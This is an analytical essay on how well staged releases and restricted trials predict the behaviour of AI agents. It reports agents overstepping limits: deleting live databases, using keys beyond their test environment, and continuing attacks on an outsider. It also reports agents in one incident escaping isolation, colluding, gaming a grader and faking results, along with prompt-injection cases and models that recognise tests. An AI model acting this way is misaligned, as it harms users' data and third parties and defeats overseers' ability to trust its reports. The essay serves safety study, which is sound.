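A later study is better evidence that performance depends on the hospital. Researchers from the University of Michigan and two other universities found that the model did worse at hospitals with more cases of sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. More than half of American hospitals were using the model by then. Hospitals with many such patients most need a reliable warning, and an average from elsewhere would have misled them most.

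### Five errors and how to catch them

These cases, together with Waymo's school bus problem, involve at least five different errors. The right-hand column lists evidence that might have exposed each one.

| Error | Example | Evidence that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden protections | Circuits in the Therac-20 kept a software fault from hurting anyone | A log of tripped fuses and what caused each one |
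| Unrepresentative first sites | Opower's early trials favored heavy energy users and environmentally minded areas | Early trials at some sites chosen at random |
| A changed system | A software update made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses | A repeat of the school bus tests after the update |
| A gate passed on time served instead of relevant exposure | The CPUC took encouragement from Cruise's record without injuries | A count of the collisions and emergency scenes the cars had handled alone |
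| Pressure to expand | Cruise may have removed its safety drivers too soon | Conditions for removing them, set in advance by someone with no stake in the launch |

Ariane 5 is an unusual case of a changed system, because the rocket changed while the software stayed the same. This kind of change is easy to overlook, since engineers may see no reason to retest a program they haven't edited.

Some errors also make others harder to notice. If protections hide a fault, the system's record stays clean, which makes it easier to meet a requirement for moving to the next stage that counts only time or miles.

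Pressure to expand is the hardest of the five to prove. Koopman thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers mainly for business and publicity reasons, and that the many run-ins with emergency crews should have been a warning. But the investigators Cruise hired did not examine its safety practices, so their reports cannot confirm his view.

People also press for expansion for non-commercial reasons. When Cruise asked to expand, 39 organizations and individuals wrote in support, including the National Federation of the Blind and several groups for people with spinal injuries. Many hoped that driverless cars would help people who have trouble getting around. Keeping a useful service small leaves some of these people without it, and a regulator has to weigh that against the risk of expanding too early.

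### What the failures leave out

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong. When engineers reuse software on a new rocket and it works, there is no inquiry. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that in a program of that size, reviews successfully deal with "literally thousands of problems". The accidents are therefore good evidence of how a safe record can mislead, but not of how often it does. Allcott's study is less affected by this selection bias because he included every Opower trial that began before February 2013, whether or not it went well.

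Small stages have also caught serious problems early, as ECT's test ships did in Rotterdam.

Cruise's history includes a partial success of this kind. About a week after the CPUC's decision in August 2023, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck and its passenger was injured. Koopman notes that the DMV promptly asked the company to halve its fleet. This quick response to a single injury reduced the number of people exposed to whatever else was wrong with the cars. But the smaller fleet still ran the same software, and six weeks later one of its cars tried to pull over with a woman underneath it.

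## AI agents released in stages

In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four steps. In February the company published a small version and withheld the largest, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Larger versions followed in May and August, and in November OpenAI published the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Each step gave the public a more capable model, but GPT-2 only produced text, so it could do no harm until a person used what it wrote. OpenAI also could not reverse a step, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

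An AI agent can do damage directly, for example by deleting files or spending money. Developers can widen its reach in three ways. Staging by setting moves an agent somewhere new, such as from a code repository to a web browser. Staging by user opens an agent to more or different people. Staging by permission lets an agent take more actions without asking anyone. Developers often do two of these at once, which makes it harder to work out what caused a problem.

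### Code repositories as an enclosed setting

Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed a sample of almost a million tool calls (single actions, such as editing a file or running a command) by agents that customers had built on the company's Claude AI models. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent.

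A code repository, where a team keeps a program's source code, has some of the protections of an enclosed site. Automated tests check whether a change has broken the program. Version control software keeps every earlier version, so a programmer can undo a bad edit in seconds. On many teams, a person also reviews each change before it reaches customers. Anthropic suggests that easy testing and review help people trust coding agents, and that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an agent's work can take significant effort.

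These protections cover only the repository. A coding agent often runs commands on a programmer's computer, where it may find passwords for other systems. Version control can restore deleted code, but not customer records the agent deletes from those systems.

As at a mine, a good record in a repository may mean that the system is reliable or that safeguards are containing its mistakes. If reviewers reject an agent's faulty changes, customers see no failures, whether the agent makes one serious mistake a year or one a day. Counting the rejected changes would help distinguish these cases.

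### Into the browser

An agent working in a browser reads material written by strangers, some of whom may want to mislead it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

Anthropic began with a pilot in August 2025, giving 1,000 paying subscribers a Chrome extension that let Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Before Anthropic added new defenses, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for a mailbox cleanup, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking first. The new defenses cut the success rate to 11.2%. For four types of browser-specific attack, such as those using invisible form fields, they cut it from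 35.7% to zero.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". However, Anthropic ran these tests in a mode that let Claude act mostly without confirmation. Most pilot users had more protection because the default settings required them to approve risky actions.

The pilot also blocked Claude from financial sites, among others, and Anthropic advised users to start with sites they trusted. These precautions limited the possible harm, but the pilot therefore produced little evidence about the sites where a hijacked agent could do the most damage. The published success rates come from Anthropic's own attacks and do not measure how often anyone attacked the 1,000 users.

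In 2026 Anthropic opened the Claude in Chrome extension to every paid plan. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in a test the company first developed for the pilot. Anthropic retired that test and had professional attackers supply stronger attacks. The results below count only attacks that reached the model.

| Model and safeguards, on the harder test | Attacks that succeeded |
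|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 with the 2026 safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 with the 2026 safeguards | 0.3% |

In November 2025, Anthropic reported significant progress against an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work. The safeguards from that month made almost no difference on the harder test. Anthropic later reported on a help page that attacks succeeded less than 0.08% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, but that figure is also for known techniques.

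The mix of scenarios is harder to predict for an agent than for a car because an attacker who finds a weakness will use it again, whereas the weather does not change in response to how a robotaxi handles it. If 10,000 agents read a malicious page that had the 0.3% success rate, it would hijack about 30 of them.

The 2026 release opened the extension to many more users and let Claude act without approval for each step, after an automated safety check. If harmful incidents became more common, Anthropic would have to separate the effect of the new users from that of the new permissions.

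### An office shop

For about a month in spring 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a well-enclosed setting. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler. The agent's email tool could not send real emails.

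The shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

Customers made things worse by talking Claudius into discount codes, lower prices and free goods, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop whose customers were almost all staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. At the end of March, it sent messages about a colleague who did not exist, then promised to deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what triggered this.

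For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what each item cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that one of the most useful changes was making the agent follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times before it gave a quote. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London.

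Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, much as Ariane 5's backup unit had the same software fault as the main one.

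The improvement in profits probably overstates how much the agents improved. Anthropic notes that its employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the shop faced less pressure than before. Those who kept testing it found new weaknesses:

- An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.
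- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to recruit the employee who had reported it as a security officer. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the $10 an hour it offered was well below California's minimum wage.
- During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a large group had voted for a colleague's suggestion, and then proposed adding the colleague's own name to it. Claudius announced that the colleague was now the actual chief executive.

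Employees or the project's overseers stepped in each time, and the agents still had to check with a person before buying anything. None of the plans went through, so none of these three problems would have shown up in the shop's finances.

Anthropic then handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Months of testing by Anthropic's own staff had not made the agent robust against these outside users.

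Andon Labs has since opened businesses to the public. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes its San Francisco store, where an agent named Luna chooses the products and prices. According to Willison (2026), another agent, at a café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent also advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. A few months earlier, Claudius had no authority to hire. These anecdotes show what kinds of errors the agents make, but nobody can calculate how often they make them without a count of all their orders and decisions.

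### Purchases

OpenAI began letting people buy goods inside its chatbot ChatGPT in September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that users had to agree explicitly to each step of a purchase. OpenAI removed the feature, at least for a time, on March 4, 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Companies also drop features for commercial reasons, so the removal alone is not evidence of a safety problem.

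By October 2026 an agent could put groceries in a cart and pay for them if the retailer gave it access, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). Retailers disagree about how much agents should be allowed to do. Amazon blocks agents from other companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). A developer therefore does not control every stage of an agent's release into online shopping, because each retailer can set its own rules for access.

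Anthropic tested purchases without human approval in an office experiment in December 2025. Each of 69 employees had a Claude agent with $100 to spend, and the agents negotiated trades of the employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then exchanged the goods. One man's agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

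Anthropic also ran three parallel markets, in which no goods were exchanged, to compare a stronger model with a weaker one. In the two markets that mixed both models, people with the stronger model completed about two more deals on average. The stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker one sold the same bicycle for $38. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

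In Anthropic's trial, the volunteers with the weaker model got worse results and did not notice, so a company that counted only reported problems would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic says it does not recommend deploying agents this way in the real world. The volunteers were also colleagues, who had little reason to cheat each other.

### Damage to live data

The most serious known accidents with coding agents happened when the agents reached data that a business was using. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the freeze evidently did not block the agent's commands.

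On April 24, 2026, an agent from the coding company Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent had been working in a test environment, where mistakes should not affect customers. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, based on the founder's account, reports that after a problem with its login details, the agent found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups.

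PocketOS had a test environment, but the key let the agent act outside it. A mine's fence keeps a truck on the site whatever its software does, whereas the boundary of a test environment depends on which keys the agent can find. When asked to explain what it had done, the agent wrote a long confession. Such text is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible account that doesn't match what happened. The cloud company Railway later said it had restored the data.

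Newer models have not put an end to such accidents:

- In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.
- Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.
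- In October 2026 an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television series. The raw footage survived. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage. The count cannot be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely over the same period. Public reports probably miss many accidents, since a company has little reason to announce that it lost its customers' data. Some reported accidents may also turn out to be less serious than they first seemed, as happened at PocketOS.

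### Fewer approvals

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it wrote any file or ran any command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Users could turn these requests off. In a February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

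Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. But the interruptions are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, which need more help.

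Most Claude Code turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest ones grew. In October 2025, one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then declined somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it. Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though not necessarily at the right moments.

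Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. When its own staff used the agent, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is good evidence that the agent had become more useful, but much weaker evidence about rare, destructive mistakes, which hardly affect a success rate.

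In the wider sample of customers' agents, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model classified each action in isolation. It tended to overestimate human involvement and could not always distinguish real work from tests.

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and small-team users of Claude Code for approval by default. In "auto mode", a classifier (an automated check) reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic argues in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users had come to approve requests out of habit. They approved 97% of requests, and a quarter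 of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. Many users had already widened the agent's permissions without waiting for evidence that this was safe.

Anthropic compared human approval with a classifier in a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

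The classifier let 116 of the commands through, and the testers stopped six of these. Requiring both checks would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of serious harm across all use.

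Two outside companies tested the classifier for Anthropic. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Because repeats of one scenario are not independent, the 3/n rule should count each scenario once, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 4%. If all 720 attempts were independent, the limit would be about 0.4%.

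Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any version could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package that looked like a normal part of its job. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

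The classifier also produces a record of near misses that an incident count would leave out, which the Therac-20's tripped fuses could have provided too. Inside Anthropic, it stopped one agent from shutting down hundreds of processors that were training AI models and another from publishing an internal report on a public site.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. The published safety data covered only Claude Code. Anthropic had used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but people use those products for many kinds of work that have no automated tests or version control, so the same classifier error could do more lasting harm there.

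### Different users, different models

A release staged by user usually starts with a small group and expands to everyone. Auto mode began as a preview on one business plan and became the default for most individual subscribers. In November 2026 Anthropic instead released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, presumably because those safeguards would block some of their legitimate work.

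Limiting Mythos to approved organizations is a safeguard, like a mine's rule that only trained people may enter. Even years without misuse by those organizations would be little evidence of what criminals would do with the same model. Public use of Fable can show how often people try to get around its safeguards and how often they succeed, but not what the model would do without those safeguards.

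Developers also replace their models quickly. Project Vend used three models in 2025, and the autonomy study ended before Claude Opus 5 came out. A developer cannot assume that one model's results apply to the next. On the harder browser test, newer models generally resisted attacks better than Opus 4.5, but Fable 5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 with the same kinds of safeguards. Developers can rerun an old test on a new model, but they have to start a new record of real use for each one. Test results may also differ from real use if a model can tell it is being tested.

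## Whether restricted trials predict how AI agents behave

Before a new model has been put to real use, its developer has to rely on tests. A test is the most enclosed setting an agent works in, because the developer chooses the tasks, decides what counts as success and can start again after a failure.

### Passing the tests and passing review

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a fix for each problem, and an automated grader runs tests on it. A project's maintainers may reject a fix that passes the tests, because they also have to maintain the code afterwards. An agent that scores 60% may therefore solve fewer than 60% of such problems in practice.

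METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 fixes by AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), they would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automated tests.

Maintainers' judgments vary too. When METR gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its fixes approved would get 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the automated ones on average, compared with 35 points without it.

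Some rejected fixes only had poor style or did not follow the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a rejected fix. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The newest of the five models also dates from 2025. The study is better evidence about the automated grader, which missed faults that its tests did not cover, than about the agents.

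Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, and such tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. METR found this error in one of the 27 problems it checked. In this sample, the automated scores were much more likely to overstate the agents' performance than to understate it.

### Getting it right every time

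An agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants with different names, wording or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

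If a model gets c of its six answers right, the chance that four answers picked at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. With five right answers out of six, this is 5/15, or 33%, even though the model was right 83% of the time. Multiplying the result for all four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

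The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. The last column below shows what the stricter score would have been if every attempt had the same independent chance of failing.

| Model | Single attempt | All 16 attempts | All 16, if failures were evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
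| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The real scores are higher because failures cluster on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. A trial quickly exposes a question that a model always fails, but a model that fails a question one time in 20 has about a 74% chance of answering it correctly six times in a row.

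Different tasks were also hard for people and for models. Human testers did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the testers' best tasks, but the models were weak at both. A manager who starts an agent on the tasks that look easiest to a person may therefore choose a poor first stage.

Reasoning settings also affect performance. When the researchers reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its stricter score fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. A company that tests an agent at a high setting and then lowers the setting to save money has changed the system, much as a software update would.

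The benchmark exaggerates how often models fail at simple things, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but the researchers did not ask them to answer repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. The models worked without tools and answered in one turn, so the scores do not measure how well an agent recovers from its own errors.

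### Whether models can recognize a test

Unlike a haul truck in a mine, an AI model may behave differently in a trial because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness."

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, including chats and coding sessions, and asked each model which kind each record was. They chose the wording of the questions separately for each model to get its best performance. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

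Some of this ability may come from irrelevant clues, such as which model wrote the conversation. All the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more real than those written by other models, and which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

Researchers can also make tests harder to recognize. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, mixed its own staff's coding sessions with similar tasks run through its testing software. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models did little better than chance at telling the two apart. But when prompted, two Claude models could distinguish real sessions from tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. This suggests that ordinary work is easier to imitate than the situations that matter most for safety, in which a model could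 do serious harm.

### Whether it changes what they do

A model could recognize a test and still behave as usual. To find out whether this awareness affects behavior, researchers have changed the awareness directly with a technique called steering. They find a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to an idea, then strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model works.

The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025 by suppressing internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Its good results in ordinary tests had therefore depended partly on recognizing that they were tests.

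Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem steered several open models to be more or less aware of being tested. In realistic scenarios, QwQ carried out 36% of harmful tasks. This rose to 56% when the researchers strengthened its awareness and fell to 29% when they weakened it. With Qwen3, weakening awareness raised the figure from 20% to 42%. A test could therefore make QwQ look more dangerous than it is and Qwen3 look safer.

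Some of these differences may arise from how a model interprets the purpose of a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B in response to harmful requests. The model's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it treated the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated it as a test of its limits.

Developers often look for evaluation awareness by searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. In 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model made such remarks so often. The tests included scenarios about blackmail and murder. The company said it did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

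But a model can behave differently in tests without mentioning the test in its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use a harmless programming convention more often in tests than in real use. They then regenerated parts of the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still used the convention 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. The result shows that searching the reasoning for such mentions can miss a difference in behavior, but because the researchers trained that difference into the models, it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary models.

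Some of these experiments measure whether a model can identify a test, and others measure whether it mentions the test or acts differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that about three more weeks of training on the same data roughly doubled how often one open model mentioned being tested. A test that worked on one version of a model may therefore be less informative about the next.

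### A real person mistaken for part of a test

In July 2026, a model mistook the real world for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the evaluation. The model's reasoning described the people it targeted as "personas" created for the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real outsider. After about four additions, when asked directly, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. It still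 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Asking a model which actions would be wrong is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do in the middle of a hard task. Five other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although the size of the gap depended on how the researchers phrased the question for some of them.

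The institute then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether Mythos 5 was an isolated case. Each model had a legitimate cybersecurity task and an opportunity to attack someone unconnected with the task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
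|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

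Two models had clean records, but both records are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not find a way to carry out an attack, so it might do worse in a setting with fewer obstacles, as a truck tested only behind a fence might on open roads. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, but the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had better values or were better at spotting the test.

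Another reason GPT-6 Astra's 32% is uncertain is that in 89% of its runs, it concluded that its tools were returning invented results. It might have been more careful if it had believed the targets were real, but the attacks were outside its instructions either way.

Anthropic's tests before release gave little sign of how much Mythos 5 would differ from its predecessor. Anthropic rated Mythos 5's alignment as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than that of other companies' models, but noted that it sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted attacks more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, though the real difference may be smaller because Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue. AISI had also switched off the cybersecurity filters that normally limit such behavior.

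### When the enclosure fails

An AI agent's enclosure is software, so an agent that is good at finding software flaws may find flaws in the enclosure too.

That month OpenAI also lost control of a cybersecurity evaluation. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

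The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the automated grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and less to steal answers. They also believed that the grader would check how they had obtained each answer, so they worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents would apparently have passed if they had submitted the answers they had already worked out by cheating.

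More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the shared message board quickly joined the attack. In their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the group's research to be useful, and because they tended to help other agents.

A smaller trial might not have revealed any of this. A mine that tests 5 trucks instead of 100 learns less about rare failures, but each truck drives as it would in the larger fleet. An agent running alone, by contrast, would have had no other agents to cooperate with. METR found that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents sacrificed their own chances to gather information for the others. The 3/n rule would not help, because it assumes that one trial does not affect the next.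 Even thousands of clean runs by isolated agents would be little evidence of how agents behave when they can talk to each other.

The incident also damaged the evidence that investigators needed. A haul truck does not alter its own records, but at least 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts contained results that agents had faked. The fakes METR noticed were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning showed that they meant to deceive the grader, not people. However, METR could not rule out larger fakes that it had missed.

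METR's account has other limits. The investigators relied on AI agents to analyze most of the material because there was so much of it, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. They could not run the main model involved. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which excluded whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern. It could also remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that the report discloses any case where OpenAI withheld information important to METR's conclusions.

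OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. Like the tripped fuses on the Therac-20, this was an early warning of a problem that had not yet hurt anyone.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether a failed trial matters depends on how much harm it can do before someone corrects it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used this idea to define a simpler version of the alignment problem in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so that only the system's average behavior over a long period counts. That period must be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

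*Low vs high stakes alignment* restates the condition with two quantities, the most harm that one action can do and the delay before retraining, which might be one to three months. If one action can cost at most B, and the system takes m actions before its developer can correct it, the total loss cannot exceed

m × B

For example, if an agent makes 50 purchases a day of up to $100 each and its developer needs a week to fix a fault, the agent can lose at most $35,000 in that time. The shop in Project Vend came close to meeting this condition. PocketOS did not, because retraining the agent that deleted its live database would not have brought the data back.

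When stakes are low, a developer can tolerate failures and learn from them, and a change in the mix of scenarios causes only temporary losses. Christiano chose this case to separate the problem of giving an AI system a good objective from that of making sure it never fails badly. The low-stakes condition therefore gives no reason to expect a system that does well under low stakes to do well under high ones.

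Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) considers how a developer might bridge the gap between restricted trials and open settings. It distinguishes safe situations, in which an AI system has no real chance of escaping human control, from dangerous ones, in which it does. A developer can test behavior thoroughly in safe situations but cannot simply do the same in dangerous ones, because a failure there might be impossible to undo.

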